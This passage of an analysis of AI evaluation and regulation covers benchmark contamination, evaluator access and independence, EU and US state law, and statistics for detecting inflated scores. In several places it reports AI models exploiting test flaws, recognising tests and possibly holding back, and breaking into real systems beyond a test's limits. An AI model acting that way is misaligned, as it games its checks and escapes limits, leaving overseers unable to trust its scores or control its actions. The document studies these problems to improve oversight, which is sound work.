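Fifty problems are also too few to detect modest score inflation. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the standard error of its score on the reserve is 6 percentage points, and only a gap of about 13 points between its scores on the reserve and on the remaining problems would clearly exceed chance. The reserve could expose a model that had memorized most of the solutions, but probably not one that had gained five points from repeated practice.

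Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. Doing so from the start would have prevented most of the damage. A benchmark this expensive needs a sponsor, and Epoch had approached several. If readers had known about OpenAI's interest in the score when it appeared, they could have allowed for it.

### Access beyond the public interface

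An evaluator who uses only the public version of a model may underestimate what it can do. Tlaie and Farrell describe four levels of access in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025). With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. With "de facto white-box" access, the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. White-box access gives the evaluator everything, including the weights. Tlaie and Farrell found that most outside assessments used only black-box access.

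Refusals are the simplest reason testers need more access. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards make it refuse a third of those it could complete. It would score 40%, which is a fair measure of the protected product but understates what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards. OpenAI has given some testers "helpful-only" models, which answer any request, and has let others test a model both with and without its safety measures. Testers also need to know which version they have, because a result for an early version may not apply to the one that goes on sale.

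Independent testers also need time and computing power. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The 65% figure matters to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. For the same reason, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends considering the expected cost of a success. Even with a 2% success rate, a success costs only $2,500 on average if each attempt costs $50. The playbook also reports that when UK AISI raised the token limit on one set of hacking tests from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

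The software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness, also affects test results. It includes the tools the model can use, its memory, and the rules for retrying after a mistake. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own hacking tests when the harness condensed earlier work to help the model keep track of a long task. An evaluator who didn't know to set up the harness this way would have measured a weaker system.

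Weak elicitation is most dangerous when a low score suggests that a model is safe. A developer will complain, and probably provide better tools, if an evaluator underestimates its model's programming ability, but it has no commercial reason to object if the evaluator underestimates the model's ability to help with a cyberattack. The low score then falsely reassures the public, which has reason to trust the evaluator. In that case, the developer's own score can be better evidence if its staff tried harder to draw out the ability.

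Evaluators also need records of what the model did. METR initially estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found in the records that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding these lowered the estimate to about six hours. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5, in effect, that a high score might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release, and the model still answered almost everything correctly. But its written reasoning showed clear signs in 52% of these cases that it suspected a test, compared with none in the comparison cases, so the high scores were less reassuring than they would have looked on their own.

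OpenAI now gives evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline with Codex, its programming agent. That should prevent some poor tests. But evaluators testing for dangerous abilities should do more than OpenAI suggests, because the company benefits from a low score.

### The standards of 2026

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together ten governments' evaluation bodies, published *Best Practice*, its advice for outside evaluators. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The advice covers automated tests, in which software marks the answers, and mostly leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave.

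It warns that evaluators can overfit to a test just as developers can. An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best result has partly fitted the prompt to the questions. The network suggests dividing the test into three parts that share no questions:

1. An exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for a first look at the model's behavior.
2. A tuning set with 70–80% of the questions, for choosing prompts and settings.
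3. An evaluation set with the remaining 20–30%, which the evaluator doesn't look at until those choices are final.

This makes the final score fairer but less precise. On a 500-question test, only 100 to 150 questions would count, so a score of 80% would have a standard error of 3.3 to 4 percentage points instead of 1.8. The network describes this split as a rule of thumb, and a regulator that sets a pass mark would want a much larger evaluation set.

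Evaluators should also keep full records, state whether safeguards were on, and check automated marking against human judgment. The network tells them to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences, in order to catch a faulty copy of the model. This is sensible, but evaluators who look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer.

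In its playbook, published in May, OpenAI asks evaluators to state what kind of claim a test supports: what a model can do at its best, how it compares with other models, or how well its safeguards resist attack. It also asks them to report the version tested, the tools, the number of attempts and the cost, and to explain how they checked for contamination, refusals, faulty questions and deliberate underperformance.

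These are useful standards for running a test, but neither document covers conflicts of interest or who may block a report, so one has to look at the agreements between companies and evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) requires that evaluators hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. It also announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, so they do depend on the company operationally for this project.

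Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, according to the publication terms quoted by Syzov (2026) in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

| Source | Conflicts of interest | Publication |
|---|---|---|
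| The network's advice (July 2026) | No rule | Document methods and uncertainty; no rule on who may block a report |
| OpenAI's playbook (May 2026) | No rule | Describe the test and its checks, subject to confidentiality |
| OpenAI's contract terms (2025) | Payment never depends on results | OpenAI reviews and approves reports |
| Anthropic's terms (October 2026) | No shares, no financial or operational dependence | No veto; redactions in set categories, on which METR may comment |

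### What METR's reviews of Anthropic added

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers from the company's own models. One part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Its argument has eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm was low.

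Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

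This helped readers judge how long the conclusion might hold. If good safeguards kept the risk low, it might stay low as models improved, but if the models' limited ability did, the next model could make the conclusion out of date. METR's reviewers also saw examples that outside readers could not, because Anthropic had withheld them from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

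Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they could not collect their own evidence to establish whether Anthropic's facts were right. The review also took place under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which affected their conclusions.

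Two METR publications in November drew on much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A rule that relied on the company to announce when its models had crossed the threshold could have taken effect too late.

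The public could check less of the reasoning this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other developers. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, although three weeks earlier it had announced only narrow categories for redaction. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Even with METR's access, researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

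Preparing for outside review can also reveal problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests. The company had found three by searching about 141,000 records. While gathering records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth case.

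### Objections to outside evaluation

Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

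METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are a partial reply, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to call the company's evidence "far from adequate". Anthropic also gave up its veto after Gyges wrote. But the point about authority still stands, because Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where examiners work inside the largest banks, but a bank can't make its examiners leave. Ending METR's access after a bad report would damage Anthropic's reputation. That risk may be enough to protect voluntary research, but a regulator that needs a report before approving a model can't rely on it.

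Working with several companies makes an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). If one had dropped out of the next round, its absence would have been obvious.

Expertise is harder to supply. Six people can't examine everything a large AI company does. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also argues that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare accounts with an agreed standard, while an AI evaluator often has to decide what the standard should be. This is a strong objection to treating an evaluator's opinion on that risk as a certificate. The objection is much weaker for a fixed test with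 clear answers, which a competent outsider can run with the network's advice.

Evaluators can sometimes save effort by checking a developer's work instead of repeating it. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what criminals might achieve. Few outsiders could afford to do this themselves, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed some of the training in response and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The reviewers still had to rely on OpenAI to run the experiments honestly.

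Money is less of an obstacle for the best-known evaluators than for the rest. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. The network's advice does not cover which steps an evaluator with few resources should take first. Reuel and colleagues also found that little-known models receive far less outside scrutiny than popular ones. A rule that requires an outside test of every model would therefore need to provide for the cost.

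Companies reasonably worry about security. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testers had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of a test. Some of these incidents occurred in setups with reduced safeguards. The four Anthropic incidents all occurred in tests that were built by a single outside partner and left connected to the internet by mistake.

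These cases justify strict controls on outside tests, but they don't justify keeping the tests inside the company. The July break-in at Hugging Face happened during one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Tlaie and Farrell recommend testing on the developer's premises where possible. They considered this unfeasible in 2025, but METR now does it at Anthropic. The double-blind pilot offered another way to protect the model weights.

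Commercial evaluators also compete for clients. OpenAI promises that payment never depends on the results, which protects a tester's fee for the current job but not its chances of getting the next contract. If companies can choose their evaluators, strict ones will tend to lose business to lenient ones, even if nobody behaves dishonestly. Publishing methods in full would help buyers and regulators recognize lenient tests. For a test that determines whether a model may be sold, it would be safer for the regulator to choose the evaluator and pay it from a fee charged to every developer, so that a company couldn't replace an evaluator whose report it disliked.

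## What laws, codes and government testing bodies require

None of the AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois requires a model to pass a government test before it goes on sale. The European Commission can appoint experts to test a model, and New York charges large developers for the cost of overseeing them. But companies do most of the testing and decide which results are good enough. The laws rarely mention benchmarks, and only a voluntary EU code deals with keeping test questions out of training data.

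### The EU AI Act

The *EU AI Act* places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which could cause serious harm across the EU. Article 51 puts a model in this category if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators may use benchmarks to judge this, but the article doesn't specify which ones or set a pass mark.

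The law also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The amount of computing is a crude measure of capability, since a well-designed small model can outperform an inefficient large one. But leaked test answers don't affect it, and a company can't get below the threshold by testing its model badly.

The Commission can also put a model in the category by its own decision. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria the Commission must consider, including the model's size, training data, the computing power used and the kinds of input and output it handles. The Act's full list also includes benchmark results and the number of users.

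The Act leaves open how to turn many benchmark scores into one judgment. A study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission, proposes principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few numbers. If there were many benchmarks, a leak from one test would probably have little effect on the result, but practice on a format that many of the tests share could affect it much more.

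Article 55 applies once a model is in the category. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four duties under it, including evaluating the model to find and reduce systemic risks. The article doesn't require an outsider to run the tests, and it has no rule on leaked or outdated questions.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has much more detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

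The safety chapter of the Code (European Commission, 2025) commits companies to tests with "internal validity", meaning that the results are as accurate as possible for the conditions of the test. The glossary lists ways to show this, such as using large samples, repeating tests under different conditions and reading records of what the model did. It also lists "preventing use of test data in training", for example by respecting canary strings.

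These are only examples, so a company could use other methods and still follow the Code. They also address only leaked questions and agents looking up answers during a test. The glossary doesn't mention source documents, outcomes already on record or familiar patterns, and the Code's rules on model evaluations don't require anyone to replace old questions.

Companies that sign the Code must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The evaluators must be independent of the company in their finances, operations and management, and must reach their conclusions free from its control. They also need enough time, and under the Code at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where appropriate, they get access to the model's internal calculations, a version with few safeguards, and relevant training data.

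Access to training data would help most with contamination, but the words "as appropriate" let a company argue that a particular evaluator doesn't need it.

The Code also forbids companies to store or analyze an evaluator's prompts, or the model's answers to them, without permission. This should help keep tests secret if companies comply. A company that can't find a qualified evaluator may go ahead without one if it started looking early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

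### An exemption based on benchmark scores

A company can also skip outside evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an older reference model. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code's publication or have completed a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also have no reason to expect new kinds of risk or a material increase in risk.

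Requiring a new model to score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark makes it hard to qualify by luck. Suppose the reference model can solve 80% of hacking tasks and the new model can solve 83%. On a 500-task test, the new model has about a one in nine chance of scoring no higher. If three such tests have independent errors, the chance of this happening on all three is about one in 700.

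The rule offers less protection if the reference model's score is inflated. Suppose the reference model can solve 70% of the tasks, but leaked answers raised its score to 78%. A new model trained on clean data solves 76%. It appears weaker than the reference model, although it is six points better, and the company could conclude in good faith that it didn't need an outside evaluator.

Here, the error comes from an old model's score, so examining the new model's training data wouldn't reveal it. Most discussion of contamination concerns a new model whose score is too high. Weak elicitation of the new model could cause the same mistake. The Code requires strong elicitation and a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, but a company can't choose a sensible margin without some idea of how large the errors are. Retesting both models on unpublished questions would be safer.

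### When the Commission tests a model itself

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can also run its own tests. This power dates from August 2, 2026, according to an annotated copy of *Article 92*. The Commission's official text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model to check whether a company is complying with the law, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. A company that refuses access can be fined.

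*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, or any access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the test. Switching off logging addresses the main weakness of testing through a developer's interface, and access to the host computers might let the Commission check that it is off.

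The Commission can carry out the test itself or appoint experts. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to the Commission's choice of expert but can't choose one itself. This is close to the arrangement in which the regulator chooses the evaluator, except that the Commission doesn't have to test every model.

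A test could have serious consequences, because the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if it sees early evidence of a violation and an urgent risk of serious damage. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to reply to its preliminary findings. A small number of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the company can usually read the unredacted case file.

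These experts could look for wrong answer keys or unfair marking. However, the company has no right to see the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't make clear whether the test questions count as internal, so the protection may be weaker than it looks. The regulation's provisions on evaluations also don't mention contamination or require new questions.

### Three state laws in the United States

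California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both apply to developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and place extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the California law, the framework must describe the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards and its use of third parties (DLA Piper, 2025).

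Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York and California require identical frameworks and reports. Neither law names a benchmark or mentions contamination. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and it can apparently comply by disclosing that no outside evaluator took part.

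New York could fine a company that publishes a misleading score. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the ban doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A company that honestly reported a contaminated score might escape a penalty if a court thought it reasonable to publish the score without checking for leaks.

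Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required independent audits. A California State Assembly committee analysis of *SB 53* describes a version with annual audits starting in 2030, a date chosen to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither final law includes the audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

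Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed on July 6, 2026, has nearly the same requirements for frameworks and reports. It also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

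### Auditing a company and testing its model

The text of the Illinois law requires an audit of the company's compliance, but specialists differ in how they describe the requirement. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of compliance, while *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models".

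A compliance auditor checks whether a company did what the law and its own framework required. Suppose the framework commits the company to running a certain safety test and holding back any model that scores below 95%. The auditor can check that someone ran the test, that the model scored at least 95%, and that the right person approved the release. The auditor doesn't have to test the model, and the company's records could meet every requirement even if the test questions had leaked.

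A tester examines the model directly and can discover that it does worse on new questions, but may never learn how many versions the company tried before publishing the best score, or whether an employee found the test in the training data and did not report it. An auditor with access to internal records might discover both.

Illinois auditors will have access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to work at its offices and forbid them to copy documents. Their report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and explain the audit's methods. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

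An auditor could sometimes catch contamination. If a developer promises in its framework to search the training data for test questions, the auditor can ask for the results. The audit also covers the law's ban on misleading statements, so an auditor who found leaked questions would have a reason to report them. But if the developer doesn't promise any checks, the law doesn't clearly require the auditor to look for leaked questions.

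The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Those standards cover how to collect evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but not how to decide whether a benchmark score is sound. Illinois could make its audits much more useful for judging scores by requiring every framework to include contamination checks.

### Government testing bodies

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) notes that testing remained central to the center's work, although the department now described it as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

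In August 2024, NIST announced that the institute's first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, would give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. Such agreements let government staff test closed models without a law that requires access, but they depend on the company's cooperation. CAISI also can't refuse permission to sell a model, because US law doesn't require permission.

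In January 2026 NIST published guidance on automated benchmark evaluations. The guidance is voluntary, but it could gain some force from state laws that require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards and industry best practices into their frameworks. If a company stated that it followed NIST's guidance, an Illinois auditor could check whether it did, though a company could avoid that scrutiny by promising very little.

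The UK AI Security Institute has a similar role. Its first stated goal is to develop and run tests of advanced AI systems, and it too relies on companies' cooperation. Such bodies can advise governments and companies, but they are not regulators.

A government tester that can't block a release can still keep its questions secret, reuse them across companies and compare the results. It also doesn't depend on the companies it tests for future contracts. But if companies can choose whether to take part, the government may have the least access to the models that most need testing.

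The table compares these rules and bodies. "State testing" means testing by a public authority or by experts it appoints.

| Rule or body | Role of benchmarks | Independent testing | State testing | Contamination and new questions | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Help to classify models | No requirement | No power in these provisions | No rule | In force |
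| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Requires evaluations but names no benchmark | No requirement | No power in this article | No rule | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Can exempt a model from outside evaluation | Required, with two exceptions | No power in the Code | Lists keeping test data out of training as an example; no rule on new questions | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, Article 92, and the 2026 regulation | No specific role | Commission may appoint experts | Yes | No rule, but the Commission can have logging switched off | In force |
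| California SB 53 | No specific role | No requirement, but large developers disclose outsiders' involvement | No express power | No rule | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No specific role | No requirement, but large developers disclose outsiders' involvement | No express power | No rule | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No specific role | Annual compliance audit, but no required model test | No express power | No rule | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
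| CAISI and the UK institute | Run benchmarks and other tests | Not applicable | Yes, if the company agrees | No binding rule | Operating |

### One model under these rules

Suppose a large US company releases a chatbot in March 2028. Its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the company has signed the EU Code, and the chatbot is on sale in Europe and in all three states. The company's framework allows a release only if the chatbot refuses to answer at least 95% of the 500 dangerous questions in a public test.

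The training data accidentally contained 350 of those requests, each paired with a suitable refusal. The model refuses all 350 and 135 of the other 150 (90%), so it scores 485 out of 500, or 97%. Its true refusal rate on new requests of the same kind is 90%, well short of the company's standard.

The leak doesn't affect how the EU classifies the model, because the computing power used in training already puts it in the systemic-risk category. The false score first matters when the company decides whether to release the model. The company's engineers are best placed to find the leak because they can search the training data. But a good score gives them little reason to look, as with Soofi S.

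The outside evaluator required by the Code has the next chance to find the problem. If the evaluator only repeats the public test, the model will score 97% again, which will seem to confirm the first result. If the evaluator instead writes 300 new requests of similar difficulty, the model will refuse about 270 of them, or 90%. The seven-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so the evaluator would have good reason to ask for the training data. If the company had qualified for the exemption, nobody outside it would have had to run this test.

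Next, the company publishes its results in the United States. Readers see that the model passed, and they might see that an outsider took part. State officials could act if they learned that the score was misleading, but none of the three laws expressly allows them to test the model themselves.

The Illinois auditor, who may arrive months later, could reasonably find that the company complied, because the framework requires 95%, the records show 97%, and the company followed its approval process. If the company had also promised in the framework to search for leaked questions, the auditor would notice that nobody had done so.

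The AI Office could find the leak by testing the model with its own questions, but it would need a reason to choose this model, and a score of 97% doesn't give it one. CAISI or the UK institute might find the leak before release if the company gave them access and they used unpublished requests. They could warn the company, which would still decide whether to delay the release.

Several people could therefore discover the error, but only the company is sure to have both the model and its training data. Requiring one test on unpublished questions before release would be much more likely to catch the error than requiring another review of the company's documents.

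### Who decides what the tests measure

In the example, the company also chose the test and the 95% threshold. Abdu and Jacobs argue that such choices give AI companies power over public policy. A decision about what a model must refuse, or how much risk is acceptable, looks like a technical question once it is part of a test. The company that designed the test then appears to be an expert on the social problem as well as the technology.

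Their argument depends on the difference between an evaluation and a standard. A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognized body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has rules on voting, balanced representation and handling objections. Most industries agree on a standard first and then test whether products meet it. In AI, companies and researchers often publish the test first, and others begin to treat it as the standard.

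Abdu and Jacobs add that there is little agreement on which AI tests are suitable for which purposes, so a company can choose the ones that suit it. They also note that companies present themselves as authorities on a wide range of subjects. OpenAI's safety page, for example, covers child safety, bias and elections, but being good at building language models doesn't make a company an expert on any of these.

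The essay relies on examples and public statements, and it doesn't measure how often companies' tests have changed a law or a regulator's decision. Some of the examples can also be read differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI testing was much less developed than the testing of aircraft and cars, and called for more funding for measurement. Abdu and Jacobs read this as an argument for delaying regulation and putting industry experts at the center of it. But Amodei was right that the methods were immature, and a government could fund better tests and regulate at the same time.

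The laws themselves are stronger evidence for the argument. The three state laws let large developers set the thresholds for their own frameworks. The EU Code has many more rules about testing, but its signatories still set their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. In both cases, officials have left an important policy decision partly to the companies they regulate.

A legislature could take that decision back by writing the tests and pass marks into law, but Akhtar and colleagues warn that official lists of benchmarks often can't be updated as fast as the tests become outdated. A law passed in 2024 might well have named SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI stopped reporting in 2026. Companies would also have known exactly what to prepare for while legislators debated a replacement.

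Technical standards can be easier to revise than legislation. A law could require developers to meet a standard maintained by an independent body, which could change the sample sizes, contamination checks or questions without a new vote in the legislature. Specialists in medicine or security could help write the parts on their fields. Abdu and Jacobs agree that good standards should have a place in AI regulation, provided the standards come before the tests and the public has a real say in them.

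Moving the work to a standards body wouldn't remove the companies' influence. Since the 1980s, groups of private firms have often bypassed the slower public process and written their own standards. Large companies have also supported complicated standards that smaller rivals struggle to meet, and have influenced committees by funding research and sitting as members. AI companies employ many of the people who understand these tests, so a committee would find it hard to do without them.

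Legislators should probably decide which harms matter, how much risk is acceptable, who may run the tests and who can see the results. An outside body could work out how to measure those risks and update the methods. Its members should include people who don't work for AI companies, and it should have to explain its choices in public, though it could keep the test questions secret.

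## What a clean score can and cannot decide

A benchmark score can be wrong even if a standards body wrote the test carefully, an outside evaluator ran it on unpublished questions, and nobody has found a leak. The harm depends on whether the score is too high or too low and on what the regulator wants to know.

### Which way the error points

Leaked answers raise a model's score, which can make the model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. If the test measures whether a model can help someone build a weapon, memorized answers exaggerate the danger, and a regulator may hold back a harmless product. A model that memorized the refusals on a test of how often it refuses such requests looks safer than it is and may go on sale when it shouldn't. The table compares leaks with weak elicitation and evaluation awareness.

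| Problem | Test of a dangerous ability | Test of safe behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Score too high, so a false alarm | Score too high, so an unsafe model passes |
| Weak elicitation | Score too low, so the danger stays hidden | Testers find too few unsafe answers, so an unsafe model passes |
| The model recognizes a test and changes its behavior | If it holds back, the danger stays hidden | If it is more careful than usual, an unsafe model passes |

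Five of these six errors make a model look safer than it is. The sixth, leaked answers on a test of a dangerous ability, makes a model look more dangerous than it is, though the alarm may be justified if being able to recall those answers is itself dangerous.

Leaked answers rarely lower a score, so some scores are useful even if the test has leaked. A poor result for safe behavior is a bad sign whether or not the model had seen the questions. A low score for a dangerous ability is reassuring for the same reason, but only if the testers tried hard to draw the ability out. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, describes how staff tried to do this by tuning the model's instructions, adjusting its tools for long tasks, and testing a version without safety training.

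How hard testers try matters just as much when they are testing safe behavior. Meta AI, the assistant that runs on Muse Spark, refused 99.6% of serious hacking requests in one of Meta's tests. In another, attacks intended to get around its refusals succeeded 8.2% of the time. A tester who only made plain requests would have missed most of that risk.

An error in one model's score can also distort the verdict on another. Meta uses MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, to judge whether a model could speed up AI development dangerously. Meta's Muse Spark scored 15.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0, but Meta read the records and noticed that Claude and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed to recall winning solutions in some cases. If the rivals' scores are too high, Muse Spark looks less dangerous by comparison, as would a new model compared under the EU Code with a reference model whose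 score was inflated.

### A hypothetical model that scores 92% and 81%

The following case is hypothetical. A rule requires a model to give safe answers to at least 90% of a set of harmful requests. A model gives safe answers to 92% of 400 public questions, but an independent evaluator then tries 400 hidden questions and gets safe answers to only 81%. The standard errors are

public: √(0.92 × 0.08/400) = 1.4 percentage points,

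hidden: √(0.81 × 0.19/400) = 2.0 percentage points.

The gap between the scores is 11 points. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors, or about 2.4 points, so the gap is about 4.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in a million.

The hidden score's 95% range runs from about 77% to 85%, which is enough to show that the model misses the standard on questions of this kind. The public score was weaker evidence than it looked even before the retest, because its range starts at about 89%. The regulator can refuse approval without knowing why the scores differ, provided that the hidden questions count under the rule and fairly represent the requests the rule is meant to cover.

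The regulator can't conclude that the developer cheated, or even that any questions leaked. A leak would explain the whole gap only if the model had memorized safe answers to about 232 of the 400 public questions (58%) and answered the rest as well as it answered the hidden ones. The developer could search its training data for a leak of that size. The table lists the other likely explanations and what the regulator should do about each.

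| Explanation | How to check | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The developer trained on similar questions | Ask for training records, and try a different format | The model still fails |
| The developer published the luckiest of several versions | Ask how many it tested | The model still fails |
| The hidden questions are harder | Give both sets to models older than either | The regulator must adjust the pass mark before deciding |
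| The marking of the hidden answers was too strict | Have specialists mark them again | The regulator must recalculate the score |
| The two testers used different instructions or safeguards | Repeat both tests with the same setup | The result for the version on sale counts |
| The model was more careful because it recognized a public test | Compare its behavior in more realistic settings | The model still fails, and the hidden score may be too high as well |

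Luck is the easiest to rule out as the main cause, since picking the best of ten equally good versions would add only about two points. Marking errors could account for much more. If the evaluator wrongly rejected one safe answer in ten, a model that really gave safe answers 90% of the time would score 81%. Errors like this are plausible, given how many faulty tasks OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

The setup can matter nearly as much. Meta measured how often its model wrongly went along with users in conversations chosen to be difficult. The rate was 57.9% for the model alone in its slower "thinking" mode, but 50.1% for the assistant with its product instructions and safeguards. Both figures are valid, so regulators have to specify which version a rule covers.

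Real gaps can be much larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filters that screen requests for harmful content, using 1,300 published prompts and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy was 57.2 points lower on the new prompts than on the published ones. That gap is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove a leak, because the published prompts were openly harmful while the new ones disguised the request with a harmless-looking context. A buyer would have reason to worry about the filter in either case.

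*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme result for another filter, protectai-v2. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were right, was a perfect 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data. On 200 unseen prompts it was 0.000, meaning that the filter caught no attacks. The paper attributes the drop to memorization, but a score of zero could also mean that the filter was never meant to detect that kind of prompt.

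### Whether the test measures safety

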